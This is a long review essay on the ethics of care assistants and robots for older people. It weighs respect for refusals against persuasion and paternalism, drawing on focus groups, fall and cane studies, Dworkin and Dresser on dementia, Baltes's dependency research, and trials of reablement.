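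Older people and unpaid carers also worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in. Marie would presumably work this out, so the tactic would leave her thirsty and teach her to wait.

Some older participants also thought that anyone who agrees to have the robot should accept what it does, even when it seems to nag. Bedaf and colleagues call this inconsistent with wanting the user to always be in control. The two opinions are consistent if the user can change her mind. Marie's agreement in March is a good reason for the robot to start coaching her in April, but not for it to continue after she tells it to stop.

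The groups were less willing to accept a refusal after a fall. In another story, a man called Louis falls often and does not want the robot to alert his family. The predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should call for help anyway if he stayed down. Many would let him choose, within limits, how long it waited and whom it called, but would not let him switch the alarm off. If Louis doesn't answer when the robot asks whether he wants help, calling doesn't override a current refusal, but the groups were mostly prepared for it to call even if he said no.

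These are all opinions about stories, and some of the older participants had seen the robot only in a short video. The participants didn't have to dress Marie's ulcers, so it was easy for them to defend her right to ignore a robot.

### Motivating first, then accepting the refusal

People in a care home tried to combine respect for refusal with persuasion. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) consulted 23 people about a planned robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. Five were residents, and the others were caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders.

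All the groups agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care when she refuses therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. A therapist explained that human staff always try at least twice, and that the skill lies in noticing whether a resident is weighing things up or there is no chance of persuading her. The therapist doubted that a robot could tell the difference.

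This agreement is weaker than it sounds. The study had only five residents, and Zhong and Schmiedel report only that the residents did not join the others in calling for encouragement, not that they objected to it. One caregiver put safety first when a resident who could not judge the danger wanted to walk back alone. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals so that they could step in. Zhong and Schmiedel regard this as a compromise that upholds care without fully overriding the resident. A resident who says no to the robot might see it differently if a therapist arrives a few minutes later to ask again, since the home has still not accepted her refusal.

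A narrower message would cause less trouble. The therapist needs to know that the ten o'clock patient isn't coming, and would find out at ten anyway. The robot can pass that on as a receptionist would, without mentioning the resident's mood or reasons, and tell her that it is doing so. This would not satisfy everyone in the study. One resident trusted that anything said to the robot would stay confidential, while caregivers wanted an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition.

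### When somebody else pays

An assistant that takes orders from the person it looks after may still have been set up by someone else. Often a daughter buys the device, or an insurer or local authority supplies it, and whoever sets it up may decide how often it prompts the user and who receives its reports. Sorell and Draper want the user's wishes to come before the carer's by default. The Care-O-bot can tell its user from visitors and give the user's orders more authority. That would prevent a visiting son from making it hide the biscuits, but not if he had chosen its settings before it arrived.

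Relatives are not always good judges of what the user wants. At the care home, two of the three relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, whereas residents associated respect with being able to assert their rights. In the ACCOMPANY groups, some unpaid carers expected older people to resist technology, but Bedaf and colleagues found less evidence of resistance among the older participants.

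Relatives also have interests of their own, because they do much of the extra work when an ulcer fails to heal. Sorell and Draper consider whether a person should have less say as others give up more to look after her. They are not persuaded, but they discuss only people with moderate physical disabilities, not those who depend heavily on others. An exhausted daughter has a good reason to renegotiate what she does for her mother, but it doesn't follow that she should control what the robot makes her mother do.

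Public funders have a stronger claim, at least over the device itself. Some unpaid carers in the focus groups thought a robot should go to somebody else if its user ignored it. Sorell and Draper see no objection to removing a state-funded, single-purpose device that lies unused. If a robot does several things, however, removing it because a woman rejects the walks would also take away the reminders she likes.

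The possibility of removal can also turn a suggestion into an order. One unpaid carer wanted users to sign a statement that they accepted the robot instead of going into a care home. If the alternative is a care home, a user's signature and later cooperation are weak evidence of what she wants. A funder could reduce the pressure by reviewing at fixed dates whether the device is still worth paying for, and by not collecting records of each refusal.

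### Refusals based on bad information

Marie may also refuse to walk because she wrongly believes that ulcers heal best with rest. She wants hers to heal, so her refusal works against her own aim. People who think refusal settles the matter can accept the assistant correcting her, because telling her the truth does not override her. Correcting such mistakes is the reason for having the assistant explain, and the UN committee likewise counts understandable information as a form of support.

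But the explanation has to include the drawbacks. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that a robot could help residents make more informed choices by telling them about the benefits of therapy. A robot that mentions only the benefits is mainly trying to persuade. The assistant should also tell Marie that walking may be uncomfortable and what else she could try. Better still, it could ask what puts her off. She is afraid of falling, and a walking frame might ease that fear, while another reminder about her circulation would not.

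Sometimes the assistant, not the user, has bad information. A British participant pointed out that the robot has no information about whether Marie is having a bad day, or has an upset stomach or a hangover. It is following advice the nurse gave on a weekly visit, but Marie knows how her leg feels now.

An explanation helps only if the person can take it in, and someone with dementia may not remember it. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) reports that a focus group advising on a therapy robot wanted respect for the autonomy of both people with dementia and their proxies. That doesn't settle what to do when a person and their proxy disagree.

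Even someone with a good memory may hear the facts and still believe in rest. Many younger adults hold mistaken beliefs about their health without a machine at home arguing with them every afternoon. On this view, Marie may keep her belief, even though her ulcers may heal more slowly. How acceptable that is depends on how severe the harm could be. Sorell and Draper make an exception only when the harm is major, and they concede that the threshold changes with age, since a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90.

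## The view that wellbeing can justify pressing help

Marie, the invented woman with leg ulcers, risks some weeks of slower healing when she refuses to walk. Other people risk far more by going without help. A woman who leaves her alarm pendant on the bedside table and then falls may lie on the floor all night, which can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia or pneumonia. People who think wellbeing can justify pressing help may accept that a refusal counts for something. But they expect that if an assistant explains once and then goes quiet, some users will suffer harm that a second or third attempt would have prevented.

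### What going without help can cost

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, a total of 265 times. In 143 of these falls, the person was alone and could not get up. In 141 of the 143, the person had an alarm, either a pendant linked to a call centre or a call bell in the room, but in 113 (80%) they did not use it to get help. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls left someone on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of them the person did not use the alarm. Of the 28 falls where the person did use an alarm, only one or perhaps two led to a wait that long.

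The 80% does not mean that four in five people turned down help. Sixty-two of the 113 falls happened in care homes and other institutions, where the usual alarm was a bell that someone on the floor may be unable to reach. One resident took over an hour to crawl round her bed to reach her bell. In ordinary homes and sheltered flats, people did not use their alarms in 51 of 75 falls (68%). Severe cognitive impairment also raised the odds of a long wait about eightfold, so some people may not have remembered that they had an alarm.

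Others had decided against using it. One person who fell while picking up a letter said, "It makes me annoyed if I have to have help." A woman who was wearing her pendant didn't use it because she was afraid of being taken to hospital, and spent 15 minutes shuffling to an armchair so that she could pull herself up. But another person had taken the pendant off for bed, and lay on the floor until someone delivering a newspaper heard the shouting. One pendant had stopped working after a power cut. Fleming and Brayne do not count how many people had each reason, so we can't tell from their study how much of the harm came from refusal.

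Walking aids often go unused too. Luz and colleagues (2017), in *Do Canes or Walkers Make Any Difference?*, surveyed 262 cane and walker users in central Michigan who were 60 or older, lived in the community and had no cognitive impairment. Three-quarters of those who fell did not have the device with them when they fell, although they said that canes help prevent falls. Some thought they hadn't needed it, and others had forgotten it, couldn't get at it or felt that it made them look old. Only people who fell without the device needed surgery, a significant difference from those who fell with it.

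### What these studies cannot prove

The survey does not show that the canes would have prevented the operations. If people leave the cane by the chair for three-quarters of the time they are on their feet, three-quarters of their falls will happen without it even if the cane does nothing to prevent falls. They may also leave it behind when they are doing something riskier, such as hurrying to the phone or carrying a tray. And because the survey covers only people living in the community, it misses anyone who died or moved into a nursing home after a fall.

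The same kind of evidence can make assistive devices look dangerous. *Associations with rates of falls among home care clients in Ontario, Canada* reports that clients who used them fell more often. Among those with parkinsonism, people who used a cane indoors had a 129% higher rate of falls than people who used no device. The most likely explanation is that unsteady people are the ones who get canes. Fleming and Brayne linked long waits on the floor with later moves into care, and frailty could also explain part of that link. A serious injury can result from the fall and also be the reason someone stays on the floor.

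Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the device at random, and their results are more modest. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* describes a trial of 2,600 people in England, some of whom received telecare, meaning alarms and sensors that let others respond from a distance. Over a year, 46.8% of the telecare group were admitted to hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant after one adjustment for differences between the groups but not after another. The trial measured the effect of being given telecare. The effect of using it could be larger, because an alarm pendant can't help someone who isn't wearing it.

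The evidence on hearing aids is similarly mixed. *Hearing Loss, Cognitive Decline, and Dementia* reviews the ACHIEVE trial, which gave people aged 70 to 84 with untreated hearing loss either hearing aids and counselling or health education. After three years, cognitive decline did not differ significantly between the groups overall. Among participants from an older heart study, who were at higher risk, decline was 48% smaller with hearing aids. But they made up only 238 of the 977 participants, according to *Effects of hearing intervention on falls in older adults*, so an assistant that told every user that hearing aids protect the brain would be exaggerating.

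The argument for pressing is therefore much stronger for some devices than for others. A woman who has fallen alone in her flat won't get help until somebody knows about it, so the benefit of an alarm is clear without a trial. The benefit of taking a cane to the kitchen is plausible but uncertain, so an assistant has less reason to insist on it.

### Soft paternalism and where it stops

How far an assistant may press also depends on whether the person has really chosen the risk. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him, and a soft paternalist would hold him back by force. He presumably wants to cross the river without falling in. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), held that the state may stop people from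 harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in briefly to find out whether it is.

Several of the people in Cambridge were in much the same position as the man at the bridge. The person who took the pendant off for bed did not mean to spend the night on the floor, and a bedtime reminder to keep it on would have helped without going against anything they wanted. One woman fell on the pavement outside her flat and didn't try her alarm because she thought it wouldn't work there. An assistant could have tested the range with her beforehand. People who think a refusal settles the matter could accept most of this, since none of these people had refused anything.

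Soft paternalists would disagree with the paternalist about the woman who feared hospital. She knew what the pendant was for, and her fear was reasonable. Of the 20 people in the study who had lain on the floor for an hour or more, 12 went into hospital because of a fall during the year. An assistant could offer to call a neighbour first, rather than an ambulance, which might remove her objection. If she still said no, soft paternalism would give the assistant no reason to go further.

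Some philosophers go further and defend hard paternalism, the view that concern for a person's good sometimes justifies restricting even an autonomous action. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, among its defenders, but he notes that they defend only particular acts of this kind and not policies. That distinction matters for a machine, because a rule that a developer installs in ten thousand homes is a policy even if it seldom takes effect, unlike a nurse's decision to override a patient on one bad night for reasons she can explain.

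### Decision-making capacity

Soft paternalism also applies to people who lack the capacity to decide. This makes it easy to abuse, because a helper could treat any refusal of a sensible offer as a sign of incapacity, and then no such refusal would be valid. England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids this. It requires others to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They may not treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision", or before they have taken all practicable steps to help him decide. If he does lack capacity, they must act in his best interests and look for the least restrictive option.

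Like the American courts, English law ties capacity to the decision at hand, and Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a public guide to the law, adds that capacity can also depend on the time. An assistant could therefore help a man decide by asking at the time of day when he is most alert, putting one question at a time and checking that he has his hearing aids in.

A care assistant should not decide that a man lacks capacity. A record of eleven refused lunches is consistent with confusion, nausea or bad cooking. If he gives opposite answers within a few minutes and does not seem to know what the question was, that is a reason for a person to look into it. The UN disability committee would object even to that person's assessment if it led to someone else deciding for him.

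### Earlier wishes and present ones

Dementia raises a harder problem, because a person's wishes may change as the illness advances. Suppose a newly diagnosed man tells his assistant to keep him walking every day, whatever he says later, and two years on he refuses every morning.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect choices that are bad for the person who makes them. He prefers what he calls the integrity view, that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the view that people's choices deserve respect because they usually know their own interests best, since respect for autonomy also protects smokers who think they would be better off giving up. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape his life in this way, so respect for his autonomy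 does not require others to follow his present choices. It does require them to follow the choices he made about this situation while he was competent. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man begs for one while competent, he has changed his mind and should have it. If an accident has deranged him and he then demands one, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. He admits that this view has "austere consequences". A patient with dementia might plead for life-saving treatment, and respecting his autonomy would mean refusing it because of a paper he signed years before. Dworkin allows that there may be good reasons to treat him anyway, but says that doing so would go against his autonomy.

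The law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she supports this by arguing that people tend to overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their wellbeing, that those who develop dementia often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and that many forget the values that led them to sign the directive. She wants families and professionals to consider how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would be painful or distressing.

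Dworkin would treat the man's instruction as a reason for the assistant to keep prompting him, while Dresser would give more weight to whether the walks and the prompting please or upset him today. The disagreement is smaller for walks than for life-saving treatment. Dworkin himself notes that opposing people with dementia may agitate them so much that it does more harm than good. An assistant can also try a prompt, see how the man reacts and stop if needed, whereas nobody can reverse a decision to let a patient die.

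Precedent autonomy would seldom apply, because it requires an actual earlier decision made with these circumstances in mind. A daughter who says her father always loved keeping fit is describing his tastes, and Dworkin does not think relatives may infer a decision from them. He also treats competence as a general ability, while English law requires it to be assessed separately for each decision. The man might therefore have the legal capacity to refuse a walk even though Dworkin would say he had lost his right to autonomy.

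Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* argues that people with Alzheimer's disease may still be capable of valuing things, which calls a premise in this debate into question. If the man refuses to walk because he wants to sit with his wife, he may be expressing something he cares about, and an assistant would be wrong to treat his refusal as a passing mood.

### A ladder of pressure

An assistant can press with more or less force. If a woman won't wear her alarm pendant, the assistant might tell her that it works in the garden, remind her at bedtime, or try to persuade her by appealing to what she cares about. It might also alert her daughter, or override her by switching on a fall sensor she has refused. Each step leaves her less control than the one before, so justifying it requires either a greater danger or a stronger doubt about whether she is really choosing.

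Even giving information can put pressure on someone. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) points out that ethical values appear in small design choices, such as whether a warning sounds like support or judgement. "You haven't taken your tablet" and "Your tablet is still in the box, do you want it now?" convey the same fact, but the first sounds like a reprimand.

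Reminders become more intrusive as they accumulate. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot whose resident has acknowledged a medicine reminder but not taken the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, record it for later review or remind him again. In their scoring, each further reminder adds the same amount to his wellbeing but reduces his autonomy more than the last. If every reminder added two points of wellbeing, and the first three took away one, two and three points of autonomy, the third would do more harm than good. Any such numbers are a designer's judgement, and the resident was also software, so the study can't show how many reminders a real person would tolerate.

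Persuasion can make an assistant look more trustworthy than accepting a refusal does. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, asked 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, to judge a human or robot carer whose patient refused medication. Participants thought respecting the refusal was more acceptable and rated the carer who did so as warmer, but also as less competent and less trustworthy. A developer who tuned an assistant for high trust ratings could therefore end up with one that presses more. The participants' average age was 39 and only 11.5% had ever needed care at home, so people who live with an assistant might feel differently.

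Personal information makes persuasion more effective but also more invasive. A few of the caregivers, therapists and relatives Zhong and Schmiedel consulted would let the robot mention a resident's progress in therapy to encourage her, but one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way.

Alerting someone is a bigger step than it may look. Ramanayake and Nallur score an immediate report to a care worker as equal to disobeying the resident. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson (2019) discuss a patient who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Suppose his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he drinks heavily, because heavy drinking could signal depression or interact with his medicines. They think the robot should then refuse the wine and call her. The doctor's reasons are good, but the instruction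 is hers, and it would be easier to defend if the patient had agreed to it while sober.

Better design can sometimes make an alert less intrusive. Zhong and Schmiedel describe Kim and colleagues' study of a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted it to stop filming as soon as the person asked, while caregivers thought they needed to see what was happening. The researchers then designed software that analyses the position of the person's joints instead of storing the camera footage.

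Overriding a person's refusal is the hardest step to justify, and people seem especially unwilling to accept it from a machine. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 2,150 people, who read about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They preferred nurses who disobeyed, and they accepted forced medication less from a robot than from a human. This held even when the researchers described the robot as competent, and whether or not the patient later died. These reactions to a story do not prove that a robot's use of force is morally worse. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes the roboticists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who feared that restraining people to prevent harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics".

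### An invented example of pressing against asking

Even an assistant designed to promote wellbeing without regard for autonomy might do better by backing off, because people can get rid of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version presses its users to do their exercises. They exercise on 70% of days, but 10% of the remaining users stop using the assistant at the end of each month. Another version asks once and accepts the answer. Its users exercise on 50% of days, but only 2% quit each month.

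If *u* is the share of days with exercise and *q* is the share of users who quit each month, the expected use over *n* months is *u* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) / *q*, measured in months of daily exercise per person who started.

| Period | Pressing | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Asking people to exercise produces more exercise per month than pressing them from the fifth month on, and a higher running total from the tenth. At the end of the year, 78% of the people who were asked still have the assistant, compared with 28% of those who were pressed. A developer who ran a three-month trial would choose the version that presses, which is the wrong one for anyone who needs help for years.

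Switching to the gentler version later doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that pressed for four months and then only asked would produce 4.9 months of exercise over the year, slightly less than one that pressed throughout, because the people who had quit would not come back. But the model leaves out habit. If four months of pressing got people used to exercising, they might continue without being pressed, or even without the assistant.

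The result also depends heavily on how many people quit. If pressing drove away 8% of users a month instead of 10%, it would still be slightly ahead after a year. Without reliable data on how often people abandon care assistants, designers can't yet say whether pressing would come out ahead in a real product.

Some days of use are also worth more than others. If someone needs to do exercises for six weeks after an operation, most of the benefit comes before many people have quit, so on these numbers pressing works better. But a pendant is useful only if its owner is wearing it on the day she falls. If she is likely to fall in three years' time, when she is frailer, an assistant that has annoyed her into returning the pendant by the first summer has failed to protect her wellbeing, which was its reason for pressing.

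## The view that an assistant should do less so that the person keeps doing more

Accepting help doesn't always do people good, though those who argue over whether to press it on them assume it does. If an aide buttons a man's shirt every morning, he gets no practice at buttons, and after some months he may need the help he first accepted as a convenience. On this view, a care assistant should hand him the shirt, wait, and step in only when he is stuck. People who take this view worry most about users who accept help willingly, so high satisfaction scores would not reassure them.

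Help could make people more dependent in two ways. People lose strength and skills they don't use, which is also why some worry about chatbots that do their users' thinking. Carers may unintentionally reward people for being helpless. The psychologist Margret Baltes spent much of her career studying this second possibility.

### What Baltes saw in nursing homes

*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) describes 23 days of observation of 36 residents and 17 staff. Observers recorded, in order, what each person did during morning care and sorted the acts into types. For example, a resident who washes her own face is acting independently, and one who waits for somebody to wash it is acting dependently. A nurse supports independence if she praises a resident for putting on a shoe, and supports dependence if she puts it on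 for her.

The observers recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents most often acted independently, while staff most often supported dependence. When a resident acted dependently, the most common immediate response from staff was to support the dependence. Even when she acted independently, staff were more likely to respond by supporting dependence than independence. For example, if she started putting on her cardigan, they were more likely to finish it for her than to encourage her.

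These counts can mislead, because staff who spend all morning dressing people will follow almost anything a resident does with dressing. Sequential lag analysis allows for this by comparing how often a response follows a particular act with how often it occurs in general. If staff help 60 times out of 100 whatever the resident does, then help after 60 out of 100 independent acts doesn't count as a reaction to them.

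A 1983 replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, used this method with 40 residents. Observers watched them for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. The people around the residents consistently supported dependent self-care, but independent self-care made no detectable difference to what anyone did next. Constructive activities sometimes drew support, and doing nothing drew no particular response. A resident who wanted company while she washed could therefore reliably get it only by needing help.

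Baltes called this pattern the dependency-support script, and in 1992 she and Hans-Werner Wahl reported that it also occurs outside institutions, among older people living in the community. It may also occur in assisted living. *Behavior sequences of long term care residents* compares 256 mealtime observations of 64 people in a nursing home and an assisted living facility, and the setting made no difference to how residents and their companions responded to each other.

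### Does the script make people more dependent?

The observations are good evidence that carers behave in this way, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour makes people less able. Barton and colleagues infer that staff responses maintain dependent behaviour, yet the residents they observed kept doing things for themselves with little encouragement. The researchers suggest that residents found the activity rewarding in itself, or that people other than staff rewarded it.

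The replication also found that residents' behaviour was very stable across the three occasions, and that newcomers and long-stay residents had similar profiles. If the script steadily wore down people's independence, one would expect some decline over six months, or at least a difference between those two groups. Perhaps the damage happens in the first few weeks, or too slowly to show in six months. Healthier and sicker residents had similar profiles too, which suggests that carers were not adjusting their help very closely to what each person could manage.

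Comparing people in nursing homes with people outside them doesn't settle whether being helped makes people less able. In *The influence of nursing home residency on the capacities*, Walsh and Waldmann (2008) tested the memory, senses, dexterity and mood of 50 Irish nursing-home residents who needed little care and 50 people living in the community. When they used statistics to sort the scores into two groups, 44 of the residents fell into one and 48 of the community members into the other. But the residents were on average 80 years old and the community members 71, and people often move into a home because they are already struggling. Walsh and Waldmann say they cannot tell what caused the difference.

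Better evidence comes from an experiment that Baltes, Neumann and Zank reported in 1994, in which they trained nursing-home staff to notice the script and support independence instead. Compared with an untrained group, these staff encouraged independence more, and their residents did more for themselves. So what carers do affects what residents do. The experiment doesn't show that the residents gained any ability, since they may have been able to put on their own shoes all along. Similarly, an assistant that waits a little longer might soon get its user to do more, but that wouldn't show that the user would be stronger a year later.

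### Langer and Rodin's plants

The most famous experiment in this area is Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had no decisions to make, and that the harm might be reversible. According to World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the administrator of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, held a meeting on each of two floors. She told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and staff looked after the plants.

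Langer and Rodin reported that the fourth-floor residents became more alert, more active and happier than the others. In a follow-up 18 months later, 15% of the fourth-floor group had died, compared with 30% of the comparison group. This difference made the study famous, but the researchers then found an error in their calculation. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* quotes their correction, in which they called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious reading. It also reports the psychologist James Coyne's objections to the small sample and the lack of rigorous controls. Stuart McKelvie, another psychologist, defended the work in an email discussion, arguing that deaths were only a small part of the outcomes and that the rest of the analysis looked respectable.

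His defence does not address the worst problem, which is that the researchers assigned whole floors to the two conditions and had only one floor in each. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* gives the number of residents as 91, and the database lists 45 respondents, but a kinder nurse on the fourth floor, or a bout of flu on the second, could have produced the same differences.

Even if the result were solid, it would not clearly favour an assistant that does less. The fourth-floor residents had decisions to make as well as a task to do, and nobody can tell which mattered. A robot could ask a woman when she wants to get up and which film she wants to see, and still help her dress.

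### Trials of reablement

Reablement puts the view into practice. For a limited period, usually six to twelve weeks, a team visits someone at home and trains them to do daily tasks again instead of doing the tasks for them. Governments like the idea, partly because it might reduce the cost of care. Gough, Damarell and colleagues (2025), in *Rehabilitation, reablement, and restorative care approaches in the aged care sector*, report that Australia requires providers in its home support programme to include reablement and restorative care to stay eligible for funding. After mapping 41 systematic reviews, they warn that enthusiasm for these approaches may be greater than the evidence supports.

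The trials tested different things. *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults* describes ten weeks of home rehabilitation in a rural Norwegian municipality. *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden* (Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary home care with up to three months of support from a team that included nurses, a physiotherapist and an occupational therapist, and that could visit several times a day. *Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare* (Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which five of ten Dutch home-care teams were trained to encourage clients to do things themselves. Of the three interventions, this training is the closest to an assistant that simply does less.

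Two reviews pool such trials. Cochrane's *Time-limited home-care reablement services (up to 12 weeks) for supporting older adults* includes only two trials, one of them Norwegian. *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living* (Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues, 2026) separates reablement from exercise programmes and from therapy in which people practise everyday activities. The table's certainty ratings are the reviewers' own judgements of how far to trust each estimate.

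| Evidence | People | Result compared with usual care or other controls | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults* | 61 | Own rating of daily activities 1.5 points higher on a 10-point scale | Not graded |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 237 | Both groups improved, with no significant difference | Not graded |
| Metzelthin and colleagues | 264 | No benefit for daily functioning, sitting time or falls | Not graded |
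| Cochrane, reablement | 249 | Functioning better by 0.30 standard deviations | Very low |
| Högstedt and colleagues, reablement | 291 | Own rating 0.30 points higher (95% interval −0.25 to 0.86) | Very low |
| Högstedt and colleagues, practising activities | 1,048 | Basic self-care better by 0.29 standard deviations | Moderate |

The last result has the best support. An improvement of 0.29 standard deviations in basic self-care, such as washing and dressing, would move an average person ahead of about 61% of those who didn't get the therapy, a small but worthwhile gain. Högstedt and colleagues found no significant effect on more complex tasks such as shopping and preparing meals.

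In this therapy, therapists help people practise tasks, but they also simplify the tasks, adapt the home and supply assistive products. One of the trials consisted entirely of changes to the home. A woman who can shower alone after a therapist has fitted a rail and a seat has become more independent because she received a different kind of help. An assistant that only did less for people would leave out this part of the therapy.

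The Swedish trial shows why reablement can look better than it is. People tend to apply for home care when they are at a low point, and many then get better. Both groups reported higher life satisfaction and better health after three months, and kept those gains for another three. Without a comparison group, the reablement team would have seemed successful. A company whose assistant gradually did less for people leaving hospital could easily report similar improvements without showing that the assistant had caused them.

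Ordinary care in that trial could also include rehabilitation, so the control group did not experience an extreme version of Baltes's script. Three months after the programme, the reablement group needed an average of 30.7 hours of home care and the control group 33.5, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gustafsson and colleagues' more favourable reading, people who received reablement felt just as well even though it demanded more of them. That is reassuring about the demands, but it leaves unclear what people gained from the extra effort.

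The Dutch result is harder to dismiss. The training may have done too little to change what staff did, since their confidence in encouraging clients did not differ between the groups overall, though it was higher among staff who followed the programme more closely. Alternatively, staff may have changed what they did, but the little extra dusting and dressing that clients did was not enough exercise to make a difference.

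Other reviewers are more optimistic. *What is the effectiveness and cost effectiveness*, a review from Bangor University, describes the international evidence on mobility and daily activities as strong. *Evidence and environmental scan update 2026*, from the Australian aged-care research body ARIIA, says that new studies add to the evidence for the benefits of reablement, rehabilitation and restorative care. But it groups all three with exercise and support after hospital, so a good result for hip-fracture exercises can make reablement look better supported than it is.

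The update also draws on *Community based complex interventions to sustain independence in older people* (Crocker, Ensor and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 129 trials with nearly 75,000 participants and found that some programmes may reduce independence. One combination of daily-activity training, aids and exercise seemed to leave people slightly less able to manage tasks such as shopping. Among people already receiving home care, those who also got daily-activity training, care planning and self-management advice had 0.76 times the odds of still living at home after about a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.45, so the programme could also have helped.

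Crocker and colleagues admit that chance may explain some of these findings, but think people should take them seriously. A programme might push someone to take on more than she can manage. Or she might do less for herself because somebody has started helping with painful and unrewarding tasks, which they say may be "an acceptable trade-off".

### The objection about wasted effort

Disabled activists have made a stronger version of that last point since the 1970s. Gerben DeJong, who wrote about the independent living movement, thought that someone who gets dressed in 15 minutes with an attendant's help and goes out to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours to dress alone and then stays at home. The help saves more than twelve hours a week, and the energy it saves may matter even more, because a person who has used up her strength getting dressed has none left for a job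 or for seeing friends.

The objection also casts doubt on how researchers measure success. Dressing unaided raises a person's score on a self-care scale, but the scale has no item for whether they were then too tired to go to work. A programme that turned DeJong's first person into his second would therefore count as a success.

Two nursing-home residents in Walsh and Waldmann's study show that an active life may have little to do with housework. One, a woman of 87, had moved in because her cook and cleaner had retired and she didn't want to train a new one. She still drove every day, visited friends and helped with a meals-on-wheels service. The other, a man of 88, had recently published his autobiography and was putting together a CD of his poems. Both had scores similar to those of people living in the community, although their meals were cooked for them. They may have been unusually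 fit to begin with, so they don't prove that giving up chores is harmless. But it would have made little sense to make either of them cook again for the sake of independence.

Supporters of doing less can answer that the objection works only if the person has something better to do with the time. For a man who seldom leaves his flat, getting dressed may be most of the exercise he gets, and he may spend the hour an assistant saves him watching television. He may be proud of managing alone, or want to keep the skill in case the aide doesn't turn up or the robot breaks. These are good reasons for him to choose the slow way, but they don't justify an assistant choosing it for him. Refusing to help a competent person who asks, because struggling will be good for her, is hard paternalism, as is forcing help on her. Marie's robot would have been paternalistic in this way if it had refused to bring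 her water.

Reablement can avoid the problem by starting from the person's own goals. In the Swedish trial, a woman's goal might be to climb the stairs so that she can share an upstairs bedroom with her husband. If she wants that, practising on the stairs is worth some effort, but so is getting a stairlift if the practice fails. An assistant needs to ask what the task is for, because one that knew only about the stairs would keep her climbing. Many people will give different answers for different tasks, and someone who wants to cook for herself may be happy for someone else to put on her socks.

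A machine could avoid one part of Baltes's pattern more easily than a busy aide. It has no other residents to dress, so it can wait twenty minutes while someone puts on a sleeve. If people accept unneeded help because it brings them company, the machine can also talk just as much to someone who is buttoning her own shirt. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would keep people more active, and talking to a machine may be a poor substitute for a nurse's attention.

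### Recovering, stable and progressive conditions

The case for doing less is strongest for people who are recovering. After a hip fracture or an operation, ability will probably return, practice can speed its return, and the extra effort lasts weeks instead of years. The Korean stroke survivors who gave up their walkers because they could walk better would have gained little from a machine that kept fetching things for them. However, ARIIA's update reports that regular contact with health professionals improved recovery after hip fracture beyond the effect of exercise alone. Holding back help may therefore not be the most important part even of recovery, and an assistant that did less but also left the person alone more could lose some of the benefit.

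With a stable condition, such as an old spinal injury, practice may never restore the lost ability, so the objection about wasted effort is strongest. The assistant should by default give the help the person asks for. If she needs exercise, she can get it from something she likes more than dressing. Many frail older people fall in between, because they have several minor problems and can lose strength or regain some. The trials that Högstedt and colleagues pooled mostly concern people like this, since the review left out studies of single diagnoses. There is moderate support for offering these people practice along with rails and other aids.

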